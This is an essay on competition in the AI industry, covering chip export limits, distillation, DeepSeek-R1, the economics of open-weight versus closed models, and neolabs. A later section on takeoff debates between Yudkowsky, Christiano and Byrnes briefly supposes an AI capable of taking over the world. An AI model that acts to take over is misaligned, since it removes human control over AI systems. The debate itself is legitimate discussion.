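The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese training runs appear to have grown slowly. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1 and 9.7 × 10^24 to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out fifteen months later. That is roughly a doubling each year, while the world's largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. V4-Pro was eight to ten months behind the leaders when it came out in April 2026, a much larger gap than R1's, but an August update cut the gap to between six and eight months.

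A chip shortage may well explain part of that decline, but not xAI's, since xAI is American and had built one of the world's largest collections of AI chips.

Chip limits can also lengthen the lag by making releases less frequent. Suppose a developer's models are always five months behind on release day. If it releases a model every six months, its best model is on average eight months behind. If it releases only one a year, the average rises to eleven months.

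Fogelson and colleagues expect chip limits to only delay a country's progress on abilities that have a ceiling, provided its chips and methods keep improving. On abilities without a ceiling, the limits could make the gap last. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run, which the ECI does not measure.

Restricting access to models works differently, because it denies distillers the outputs they train on. American companies can try to detect and block suspicious accounts, and Kratsios said the government would share intelligence to help them. If the companies succeeded, Chinese developers could still distill one another's open-weight models, but those are months behind the leading models.

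The surest way to prevent distillation is not to release a model. This would give up sales and make the leaders' real advantage harder to see. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were already holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty, and that this made Kimi K3 look closer to the leaders than it was. The ECI record rose from about 162 in June to 174 in November, roughly twice the usual pace, which is consistent with that suspicion.

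## Can cheaper models take the leaders' customers?

Open-weight models fit the first stage of disruption as Christensen strictly defined it. They are cheap partly because any company with enough chips can host them and compete on price. To take the leaders' main customers, they must also improve faster than those customers' needs grow. For a few days in January 2025, many investors seemed to believe that the leaders had lost their advantage.

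### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released the open-weight reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and published a description of how it trained the model. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

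Many news reports said R1 had cost less than $6 million to train. The number came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model R1 was built on. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed each chip rented for $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covers V3's final training run but excludes salaries and, as the report stated, earlier research and failed experiments. It also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000.

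The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, compares the $6 million with a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that leading training runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026, and concludes that R1 cost about a thousandth of what the leaders had expected. But the forecast was about the largest models anyone would build. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fairer comparison. Amodei said it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's saving was probably less than tenfold.

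Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday, January 27, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, a record for a single day. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. DeepSeek's app had also overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, an event that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) includes in its timeline of the year. Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, priced 63% below o1-mini, and let people without a subscription use a reasoning model for the first time. In June it cut the price of the larger o3 by 80%. (OpenAI had announced o3-mini before R1 came out, so DeepSeek can't take all the credit.)

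The leaders' sales kept growing, as cheaper reasoning led customers to buy more of it, mostly from the same companies. Business spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Six months after R1's release, DeepSeek had 1% of business usage, according to BigDATAwire, and the share of all open-weight models had fallen from 19% to 13%. Nvidia's stock price recovered.

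### Do the leaders offer more than customers need?

Gautam Mukunda, a business writer whom Christensen mentored, argued in a February 2026 Bloomberg column that the leading AI companies are about to repeat the disk drive makers' mistake. He says they are improving their models faster than most customers need and have built up costs that only the most demanding users can justify. He cites $6 billion in stock-based pay at OpenAI in 2025 and pledges of $1.4 trillion for data centres. A company selling last year's capabilities doesn't have to pay to advance the frontier, so it can charge far less and still make money.

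In this account, falling prices don't protect the leaders. The cost of a given level of performance drops roughly five- to tenfold a year, but newer models generate so many more tokens per task that customers' bills rise.

Mukunda's main example of customers who don't need a better model is the protest over GPT-4o. When OpenAI retired that model in early 2026, some users mourned it and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. This is weak evidence of overshooting. Only about 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users (0.1%) still chose GPT-4o each day, a tiny share even considering that OpenAI by then offered it only to paying subscribers. These users also wanted a warmer chatbot, not a cheaper one, and OpenAI could try to win them back by changing the tone of its newer models.

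Spending data give the argument better support. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. In October 2026, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32. The top 1% provided 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic got from Ramp's customers. A supplier that relies on so few customers has a strong incentive to build for its heaviest users, as the makers of 8-inch drives did.

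The claim that demanding customers lose money for the leaders has held up less well. Nolan reports that, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the second, though Mukunda emphasises one of those excluded costs. The claim fits OpenAI better. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company is still far from profitable.

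Mukunda also considers the objection that there may be no limit to how much intelligence is useful, and replies that the theory needs only some customers to be satisfied, as long as they make up most of the market. That depends on whether one measures the market in customers, tokens or money.

### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) draws on a survey of almost 400 American business decision-makers. Menlo invests in Anthropic. Other figures come from reports by services that connect developers to many companies' models, including OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) and Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) gives a later figure for Vercel, and Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) gives one for the software company Databricks.

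| Where | When, in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses in Menlo's survey | September | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks | November | 31% | Not given |
| Vercel | June | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | August | 56% | Not given |
| OpenRouter | Late November | 78% | Slightly over a quarter |

The token shares have risen very fast. Open-weight models had 7.3% of tokens at Databricks in July and 31% at OpenRouter the previous December. The rows probably differ because the services have different users. Developers go to OpenRouter partly to compare and switch models, while a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic doesn't appear there. Databricks's comparison counts only models it hosts. Heavy users also distort the token counts. According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), only 6.1%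 of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for a platform that serves open models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

Open-weight models have a larger share of tokens than of spending because their prices are lower. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese account of Menlo's findings, gives average prices per million tokens of $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones, more than five times as much. OpenRouter's shares imply that closed models there cost seven to ten times as much per token. The price gap is smaller for the best open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the strongest one was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price.

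The average price on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and late November, but the price of any one model fell by less. The average fell partly because customers moved to cheaper models, and partly because agents, which now send 79% of the tokens, repeatedly send their earlier work back to the model. Providers charge only about an eighth as much for input they have stored from a previous request.

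In Menlo's data, open-weight models' share of spending fell from 6% to 4% in a year, while their share of usage rose from 11% to 19%. The whole business AI market was 5.4 times its size a year earlier. If spending on models grew at the same rate, spending on open-weight models more than tripled. So these models are gaining paying customers, but the leaders are gaining revenue faster.

Some of the new customers came directly from the leaders. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) describes Lindy, a 25-person start-up in San Francisco whose monthly bill for AI models had outgrown its payroll. In June 2026 it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model. Lindy says its costs fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower answers. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese open-weight models the default for all its engineers, moved routine work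 such as code review and document summaries to them, and cut its AI spending almost in half.

The developers of these models may not earn much from such switches. 凤凰网 points out that other companies are making the money. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and a business that pays an American cloud provider to run Kimi may be paying Moonshot little or nothing. The leaders could therefore lose customers without any one newcomer growing large enough to replace them.

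### Why coding customers pay more

Businesses spend most on tasks where models work longest without supervision. Menlo puts annualised spending on AI coding products at $34 billion, of which $24 billion goes to the leading developers' own coding agents, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 69% of all business AI spending, compared with 50% in 2025. In Ramp's data, engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The most expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September. If most paying customers had more capability than they wanted, that share should have been falling.

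Much of this evidence comes from interested parties, but their own revenue is consistent with it. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by November, though the company warned in its filing that growth may slow. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of that month.

The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a finished job. In October, the average agent conversation on OpenRouter had 112 turns, and the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens. If each turn is one request, a conversation uses almost 10 million tokens, which would cost about $1.30 at Menlo's average price for open-weight models and $7 at its average price for closed ones.

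Mozilla concludes that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. But it bases this on METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model still fails half the time. Mozilla puts the horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and its estimate of the gap implies about 7 hours for the best open models. In METR's formula, with β set to 1, these horizons give success rates of 60% and 46% on an eight-hour task.

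If someone tries again until the job is done, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, then

cost per finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost of one attempt | $1.30 | $7.00 |
| Chance of success | 46% | 60% |
| Cost per finished task if software checks the result for free | $2.83 | $11.67 |
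| Cost per finished task if an engineer spends an hour checking, at $60 an hour | $133 | $112 |

In this example, the cheaper model is by far the better buy when checking is free, but not when a person has to check its work. The closed model becomes the better buy once each check costs just under $18, or about 18 minutes of the engineer's time. For a half-hour task that uses a sixteenth of the tokens, the same calculation puts the break-even point at about 12 minutes, and few people need that long to check half an hour's work. A company could therefore sensibly use a cheap model for small jobs and an expensive one for large jobs.

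The example favors the cheaper model because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. It also favors the closed model, because the best closed models cost more than the $0.70 average, although the best open ones do too. Mistakes that nobody catches are harder to price, and one faulty payment or security hole can cost far more than a company saves on tokens.

### How the leaders defend the cheap end

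Leading AI developers compete at the cheap end of their market, whereas disk drive makers left that end of theirs to start-ups. Anthropic sells Claude Haiku for less than its larger models, Google sells Gemini Flash, and OpenAI has small versions of GPT. In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models under a licence that lets anyone adapt and sell them. A customer who moves from a leader's best model to its cheapest one still pays the leader something. This is the logic behind Gilbert and Newbery's argument that a threatened incumbent should innovate first.

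The leaders have also cut prices, and further cuts seem likely. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, and that the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, rose 2.2 percentage points to 6.3% in October. Kharazian expects this to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

Wide distribution helps less than one might expect. Google sells its models through its own cloud and has more consumer products than any rival, yet its share of business spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%.

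A developer can also hold on to the companies that build applications with its models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a game in two periods. In the first, an established developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, which can range from providing good documentation to releasing downloadable weights. An application builder then adapts the model for its users and learns how the model behaves, which makes further work with it cheaper. In the second period, a rival model arrives. Openness helps the builder in the first period, but some of what the developer publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

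As a made-up example, suppose switching to the rival would cost the builder 9 if the first developer had disclosed nothing and 3 if it had disclosed everything. Ignoring fees, the builder stays if continuing with the first developer costs less than switching.

| What the builder has learned | Cost of carrying on | How open the developer can be and still keep the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 8.5 | Less than a tenth of the way to full openness |
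| A moderate amount | 6 | Halfway |
| A lot | 4 | Five-sixths of the way |

When builders learn little, the developer would have to give up too much revenue now to keep them. It does better by being fully open, charging a high fee and letting them go. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. When builders learn more, the developer should Defend, which means keeping the high fee but restricting openness. When they learn even more, it should Dominate, by cutting its fee so that builders use the model heavily and learn a great deal. It can then be more open again.

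By the same reasoning, a law that requires full openness can leave society worse off. A developer that would have charged a low fee may expect to lose its builders anyway and raise the fee. Builders then do less to adapt its model in the first period. For society, that loss can outweigh the later benefit of making the rival's model easier to adapt, although the rival gains customers.

This theoretical model holds the quality of the developers' AI models fixed, although AI developers compete mostly on quality. Still, Xu and colleagues find that a lead in applications is harder to keep when builders can apply what they have learned to another company's model. Services such as OpenRouter make switching easier, since a developer can reach dozens of companies' models through one connection. Databricks sells a feature that picks a model for each coding task, and advertises that it matches the quality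 of the best models at a 30% lower cost per task. Customers of such services can move their easy work first, without leaving a leader entirely.

### Which customers fit the theory

| Segment | Does disruption fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, high-volume work, such as summaries and simple code review | Yes | Cheaper models are good enough, and Coinbase and Lindy have already switched |
| Customer service | Probably | It rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of Ramp's classified spending between June and October, and Kharazian thinks it suits cheap, fast models |
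| Work that was too expensive before | Partly | OpenRouter's paid tokens grew 52-fold while spending grew 8.4-fold, but many existing customers also use more tokens |
| Long coding and agent tasks | Not yet | Failures are expensive, and customers keep buying the strongest models |
| Contests in which the best result wins, such as trading | No | Even a small advantage is worth paying for |
| Companionship | Not in this form | Former GPT-4o users wanted a different personality, not a lower price |

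Some companies also choose open-weight models to keep their data on their own machines, which has little to do with price or overshooting.

So far, cheap models have done best in segments that bring in a small share of the money, as Christensen's theory would predict for an early stage. Whether they move upmarket, the theory's next stage, depends on how well they handle long coding and agent tasks. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But if the closed models' task length doubles every four months, as METR's recent figures suggest, catching up would take about ten years. Customers' needs are also growing, because businesses hand over longer tasks as soon as models can do them.

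## Could a newcomer with a different method overtake the leaders?

Cheap open-weight models threaten the leaders at the low end of the market. A newcomer could also compete with the best models from the start, either by raising enough money to build the same kind of model or by finding a method that needs far less money. xAI has tried the first approach, and several neolabs are trying the second.

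### The cost of entry

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide an AI developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to a particular use is a smaller one, and running the model for customers is comparatively cheap. A developer pays the fixed costs once, however many customers it has, so the largest developers have the lowest cost per customer. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and edit text, which spreads the cost over many markets. (Running costs matter more now than they did in 2024, because a single agent can process millions of tokens on one job.)

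The fixed cost of training a frontier model keeps rising. The paper cites estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra took $130 million of compute to train in 2023 and that spending on the largest training runs had grown about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, training a comparable frontier model in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion.

Rising fixed costs can push a market towards monopoly. Suppose customers pay AI developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year. The market can then support three developers. If that $20 billion cost triples while the surplus only doubles, the market can support only two. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or revenue would grow faster. Business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026, by Menlo Ventures' count, which suggests the market has so far grown quickly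 enough to support several firms.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a leading model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and training, and that most of the $5 billion went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Spending has since grown greatly. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $17.5 billion in three months, or $15.5 billion without the non-cash charge for charitable donations. These costs include staff and sales as well as compute.

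Newcomers also find it harder to get data than the first developers did. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Google can train on YouTube and xAI on posts from X, but a start-up has no such source. Developers also learn from their users, but this gives the leader only limited protection. If each extra batch of user data helps less than the last, a smaller firm gains more from its next million users than the leader does.

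Skilled people are scarce because it takes years to learn how to train a frontier model. Researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a newcomer usually has to pay extra to hire them from the leaders. But a good researcher can find ways to use less computing power, so talent is the one input that can partly replace the others.

### xAI bought its way to the frontier, but not past it

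Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Seventeen months later, its Grok-2 model put the company third on the chatbot-voting website now called LMArena, behind OpenAI and Google. The gap in scores meant voters would prefer OpenAI's answer to Grok-2's about 57% of the time. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

Most of the money went on chips. In 2024 xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia processors in only about four months. Grok 4 nearly took the lead in July 2025, but GPT-5, which was trained with far less compute, beat it within weeks. By August 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had fallen at least six months behind.

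So Korinek and Vipra were right that capital could buy entry, but it didn't win xAI the lead or keep it close to the leaders. One possible reason is that pre-training at scale was fairly well understood in 2023, while the leaders' later gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which they published less about. Entry has also become more expensive. If spending on the largest training runs kept growing 3.1-fold a year, copying xAI's approach two years later would cost more than nine times as much.

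### What the neolabs think is missing

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the convolutional networks behind AlexNet, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. He wants to build world models, which he says let an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who founded the start-up World Labs, explains that language models learn the patterns of text, while world models learn how objects look from different angles and how they move when pushed.

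LeCun's approach is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A simple version trains the system to reduce this error:

error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

Here x is the current camera image, a is an action and y is the camera image afterwards. The encoder E turns each image into a short numerical summary, and the predictor P uses the first summary and the action to predict the second. Because the system predicts a summary and not every pixel, it doesn't have to predict how each leaf on a tree will move. To plan, it can predict the results of many actions and choose the one whose result is closest to the goal. The main technical difficulty is that an encoder could give every image the same summary, which would make the error zero and the model useless. Researchers have to add rules to prevent this.

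The best-known result comes from LeCun's time at Meta, where in 2025 his colleagues trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms controlled by the model picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in roughly 65–80% of attempts, in laboratories that weren't in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it's far from the work that customers pay the leading developers for. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), papers that LeCun's circle released in May 2026 supported the approach but showed that current models were still brittle.

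Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, thinks the main problem is generalisation. He argues that language models do very well on particular tasks but fail when the setting changes, and that making them larger brings diminishing returns (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). He favours a way of learning closer to the brain's, with internal feedback. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), started in June 2024 and keeps its research secret. Nvidia invested in July 2026 after looking at that research, and Sutskever said SSI had work worth scaling up. This is mild evidence that SSI has found something, though Nvidia also gained a customer that had mostly used Google's chips.

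SSI originally planned to release nothing before it reached superintelligence. But in August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, described the aim as overcoming current models' memory limits so that they can adapt to each user in real time. This would greatly improve a language model, but it would depart much less from existing methods than LeCun proposes.

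David Silver led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at DeepMind and then founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Silver thinks that AI trained on human text will struggle to go far beyond what people already know, and wants systems to learn mainly from their own experience. The best evidence for this is AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, played against itself, and beat the strongest existing program in each within a day of training. But games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of them, none of which is true of running a company or a laboratory. The leaders also already use reinforcement learning heavily, so Silver's method differs from theirs mostly in relying less on human examples.

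The sums these companies have raised are large for start-ups and small for frontier developers:

| Company | Money raised | Where the figure comes from | How long it would cover Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $7 billion, plus about $5 billion from Nvidia | The data firm PitchBook for the first figure, and press reports for the second | 10 weeks |
| Ineffable Intelligence | About $1.1 billion | Company announcement | 6 days |
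| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Company announcement | 6 days |
| Odyssey ML | €267 million | Report of its June 2026 funding round | 2 days |

SSI's total is the least certain. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), the company announced a first round of $1 billion in September 2024 and has not officially announced another since, apart from the Nvidia deal. The press reported another $2 billion in March 2025, which leaves $4 billion of PitchBook's figure unexplained. SSI and Nvidia did not disclose the size of Nvidia's investment, and the $5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*. Odyssey, which builds simulations of the physical world, got its money from Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, among others, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026).

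Neolabs need less money than Anthropic because they have few staff and customers. Only 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026. But even SSI expects to need computing power as well as a better idea. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI plans to have ten times as much within twelve months. Thinking Machines also has a deal with Nvidia, but it builds language models much as the leaders do. In July it was nine to eleven months behind them.

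It is unclear how different a new method would have to be. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) lists the main discoveries that led to today's models, including modern deep learning in about 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning at length in 2024. A new kind of AI might share all of these except the last, or almost none of them. The more it shares, the more of the leaders' skills and equipment remain useful. V-JEPA 2, for example, is built from transformers, despite LeCun's criticism of language models. Large organisations have made most of the recent advances on this list. Google developed the transformer, and OpenAI released the first popular chatbot and the first reasoning model.

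### Would anyone see it coming?

People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether a small team could suddenly overtake everyone else. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) traces the disagreement to a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as many people improved many technologies. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find the key to general intelligence and pull far ahead.

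Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human feedback at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual change in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be valuable enough to attract heavy investment in the approach. If a project can raise a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world without taking it over. Christiano also argued that useful technologies seldom depend on one secret ingredient, and that progress is smoother where people are already spending heavily. On this view, by the time the decisive system arrives, its inventors should be competing with an industry that has invested trillions of dollars.

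If Christiano is right, a newcomer with a new method has little chance of surprising the leaders, because they will see an early version and have time to copy it or buy the company.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will always be an earlier version, but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. His comparison is with a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and everything depends on the multiplication factor:

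| Multiplication factor | Neutrons after 10,000 generations, starting with a million |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | About 45 |
| 1.001 | About 22 billion |

Two piles of uranium can be almost identical, yet the chain reaction dies out in one and runs away in the other. An observer who had seen earlier piles nearly work might have learned little from them. Yudkowsky also points out that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have not got even part of the way to the Moon. Christiano thinks this comparison shows only that evolution was not trying to produce useful intelligence. AI developers are trying to, so he thinks they will find the useful versions earlier.

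Yudkowsky's examples from AI are better evidence that progress can be sudden than that newcomers can overtake the leaders. He cites AlphaGo, which broke the earlier trend in computer Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than its rivals. Both came from DeepMind, which Google already owned, and he suggested that only DeepMind had known how to combine so many existing pieces. These examples are a reason to watch the organisations with the most skill and money. Bitcoin, another of his examples, did come from an unknown outsider, but nobody had been spending billions of dollars a year looking for it.

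### Byrnes's case for a small team

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a more specific reason to expect an outsider to overtake the leaders. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise to superintelligence.) Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. He cites the brain as proof that this core exists, arguing that the human genome is too small to hold instructions for every skill, so the brain must rely on a compact learning method. That method was enough for humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. He thinks researchers are using huge amounts of compute and engineering to make up for what language models lack.

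Byrnes then makes three guesses. Training an AI that learns like a brain will take about a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022, perhaps on one gaming graphics card. Once the method does anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take no more than about 30 person-years of work. The whole change, from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, will take two years at most and might take a week. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train such a system, so the leaders' data centres would not stop newcomers from competing.

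Byrnes also explains why Christiano's slightly worse version might attract no money. Language models learn quickly from human writing, so even early ones are useful. A system that has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did, is useless for a long time and then improves past human level with little extra work. Until it can do something that language models can't, few customers or investors will care. Byrnes says anyone who expects slow progress after that point should be able to name the bottleneck that would cause it.

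Byrnes's compute estimate is very bold. A thousandth of what Google used for PaLM in 2022 is about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, some 200,000 times less than the roughly 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4. By comparison, all the progress in language-model algorithms from 2012 to 2023 is usually estimated to have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Another rough estimate puts the computation a human brain performs while growing up at 3 × 10^23 operations, over a hundred times Byrnes's figure. But that much computation would have cost only about $200,000 in 2025, so many small groups could afford to try even if his figure is a hundred times too low.

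The claim about person-years seems weaker. Critics reply that the basic recipe for a language model would also fit into about thirty pages, yet many people worked for years to get from the first versions to today's. They add that developers could probably combine a new learning method with existing language models. An early version would then be useful sooner, which would draw attention to it, and the companies with the best language models would gain most from it. Researchers may also have already found much of what makes the brain work. Several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well, but none is dramatically better, which suggests that they share a limit that clever design doesn't easily remove.

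Byrnes admits that valuable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for years, but gives some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also asked why nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and answered that hard problems may still have simple solutions. Mathematicians and AI systems have since settled the hypothesis, in November 2026. This fits his general point that a problem can go unsolved for decades and then be solved. But it counts against his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and not become researchers. If AI can prove famous theorems, it might also find the missing method, which would favor the leaders because they have the most AI.

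Byrnes thinks the wait will probably be 5–25 years, though he calls this little more than a guess. His scenario can't be ruled out, because the brain learns from far less data than a language model does and nobody fully knows how. But several unusual things would all have to be true: the method would have to be simple but still undiscovered, need very little compute and very little further work, and have no early version good enough to alert the leaders.

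### A hundredfold better method

Suppose that a newcomer does find a much more efficient method. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this might not be enough. The paper describes performance, p, as the result of two steps:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

A model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on compute, how many operations each dollar buys, and how efficient the algorithm is. Cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms each have two effects. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who still spends the old amount gets a better model. Small developers can therefore match the leaders' earlier models, but by then the biggest spenders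 have better ones.

The basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. A newcomer's opportunity comes from the period when it has the method and the leader doesn't. As an example, take a newcomer with a thousandth of the leader's compute and a method that is 100 times as efficient. The table measures each side's compute by how much the old method would need to do as well:

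| Stage | Newcomer | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 1,000 | Leader 1,000 times ahead |
| Newcomer uses the new method | 100 | 1,000 | Leader 10 times ahead |
| A year later, newcomer has 50 times its original compute and leader has 5 times | 5,000 | 5,000 | Level |
| Leader copies the method | 5,000 | 500,000 | Leader 100 times ahead |

The discovery alone doesn't put the newcomer in front, because a hundredfold improvement still leaves it tenfold behind a leader with a thousandfold advantage in compute. If the leader's compute also grows fivefold a year, the rate for the largest training runs, the newcomer has to increase its own fiftyfold to draw level after a year. If the leader copies the method after six months, the newcomer has to increase its compute about 22-fold in that time to draw level first.

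A newcomer might have the money to scale up fiftyfold. If the leader's training run cost $1 billion at the start and the newcomer's cost $1 million, a run fifty times larger would cost the newcomer $50 million, which AMI Labs could pay many times over. With the same method, a newcomer that already had a twentieth of the leader's compute would be five times ahead immediately. Once the leader copied the method, the newcomer would be back to a twentieth of the leader's level, so the length of its lead depends almost entirely on how fast the leader can copy.

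If the method is a scale-dependent innovation, the leader gains even more from copying it than the table shows. But if customers need only a certain level of performance, the newcomer may keep them after losing the lead, since a model at 5,000 might already be good enough. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling.

### How long would copying take?

Reasoning models give the best recent estimate of how long competitors take to copy a new method. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing the training recipe, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Google released an experimental reasoning model three months later, DeepSeek released R1 after four months, and Anthropic added extended reasoning to Claude after five. These companies had probably been working on similar ideas already, so a method that none of them had studied would take longer to copy. Matching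 a model's performance can also take longer than releasing a similar model. Chinese developers took seven to nine months to match the scores of several later OpenAI models.

Secrecy can extend a newcomer's lead. The leaders have also become much more secretive. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. World-model companies are following their example. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even some of these companies' partners and suppliers don't know exactly what they are building, apparently because the companies fear that rivals would copy them or enter their markets first. But a company that keeps its work secret earns nothing from customers and has to rely on investors, who usually want to see the research. Nvidia, for example, saw SSI's research and also does business with most of SSI's rivals.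 Once the company sells a product, everyone can see what the method can do, and competitors can train their own models on its outputs.

Patents offer little protection. American courts are reluctant to accept patents on mathematical ideas that run on ordinary computers, and it is hard to prove what a rival did inside its data centre. A patent application also normally becomes public after eighteen months, and competitors could then learn how the method works. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and nearly everyone else built their businesses on transformers.

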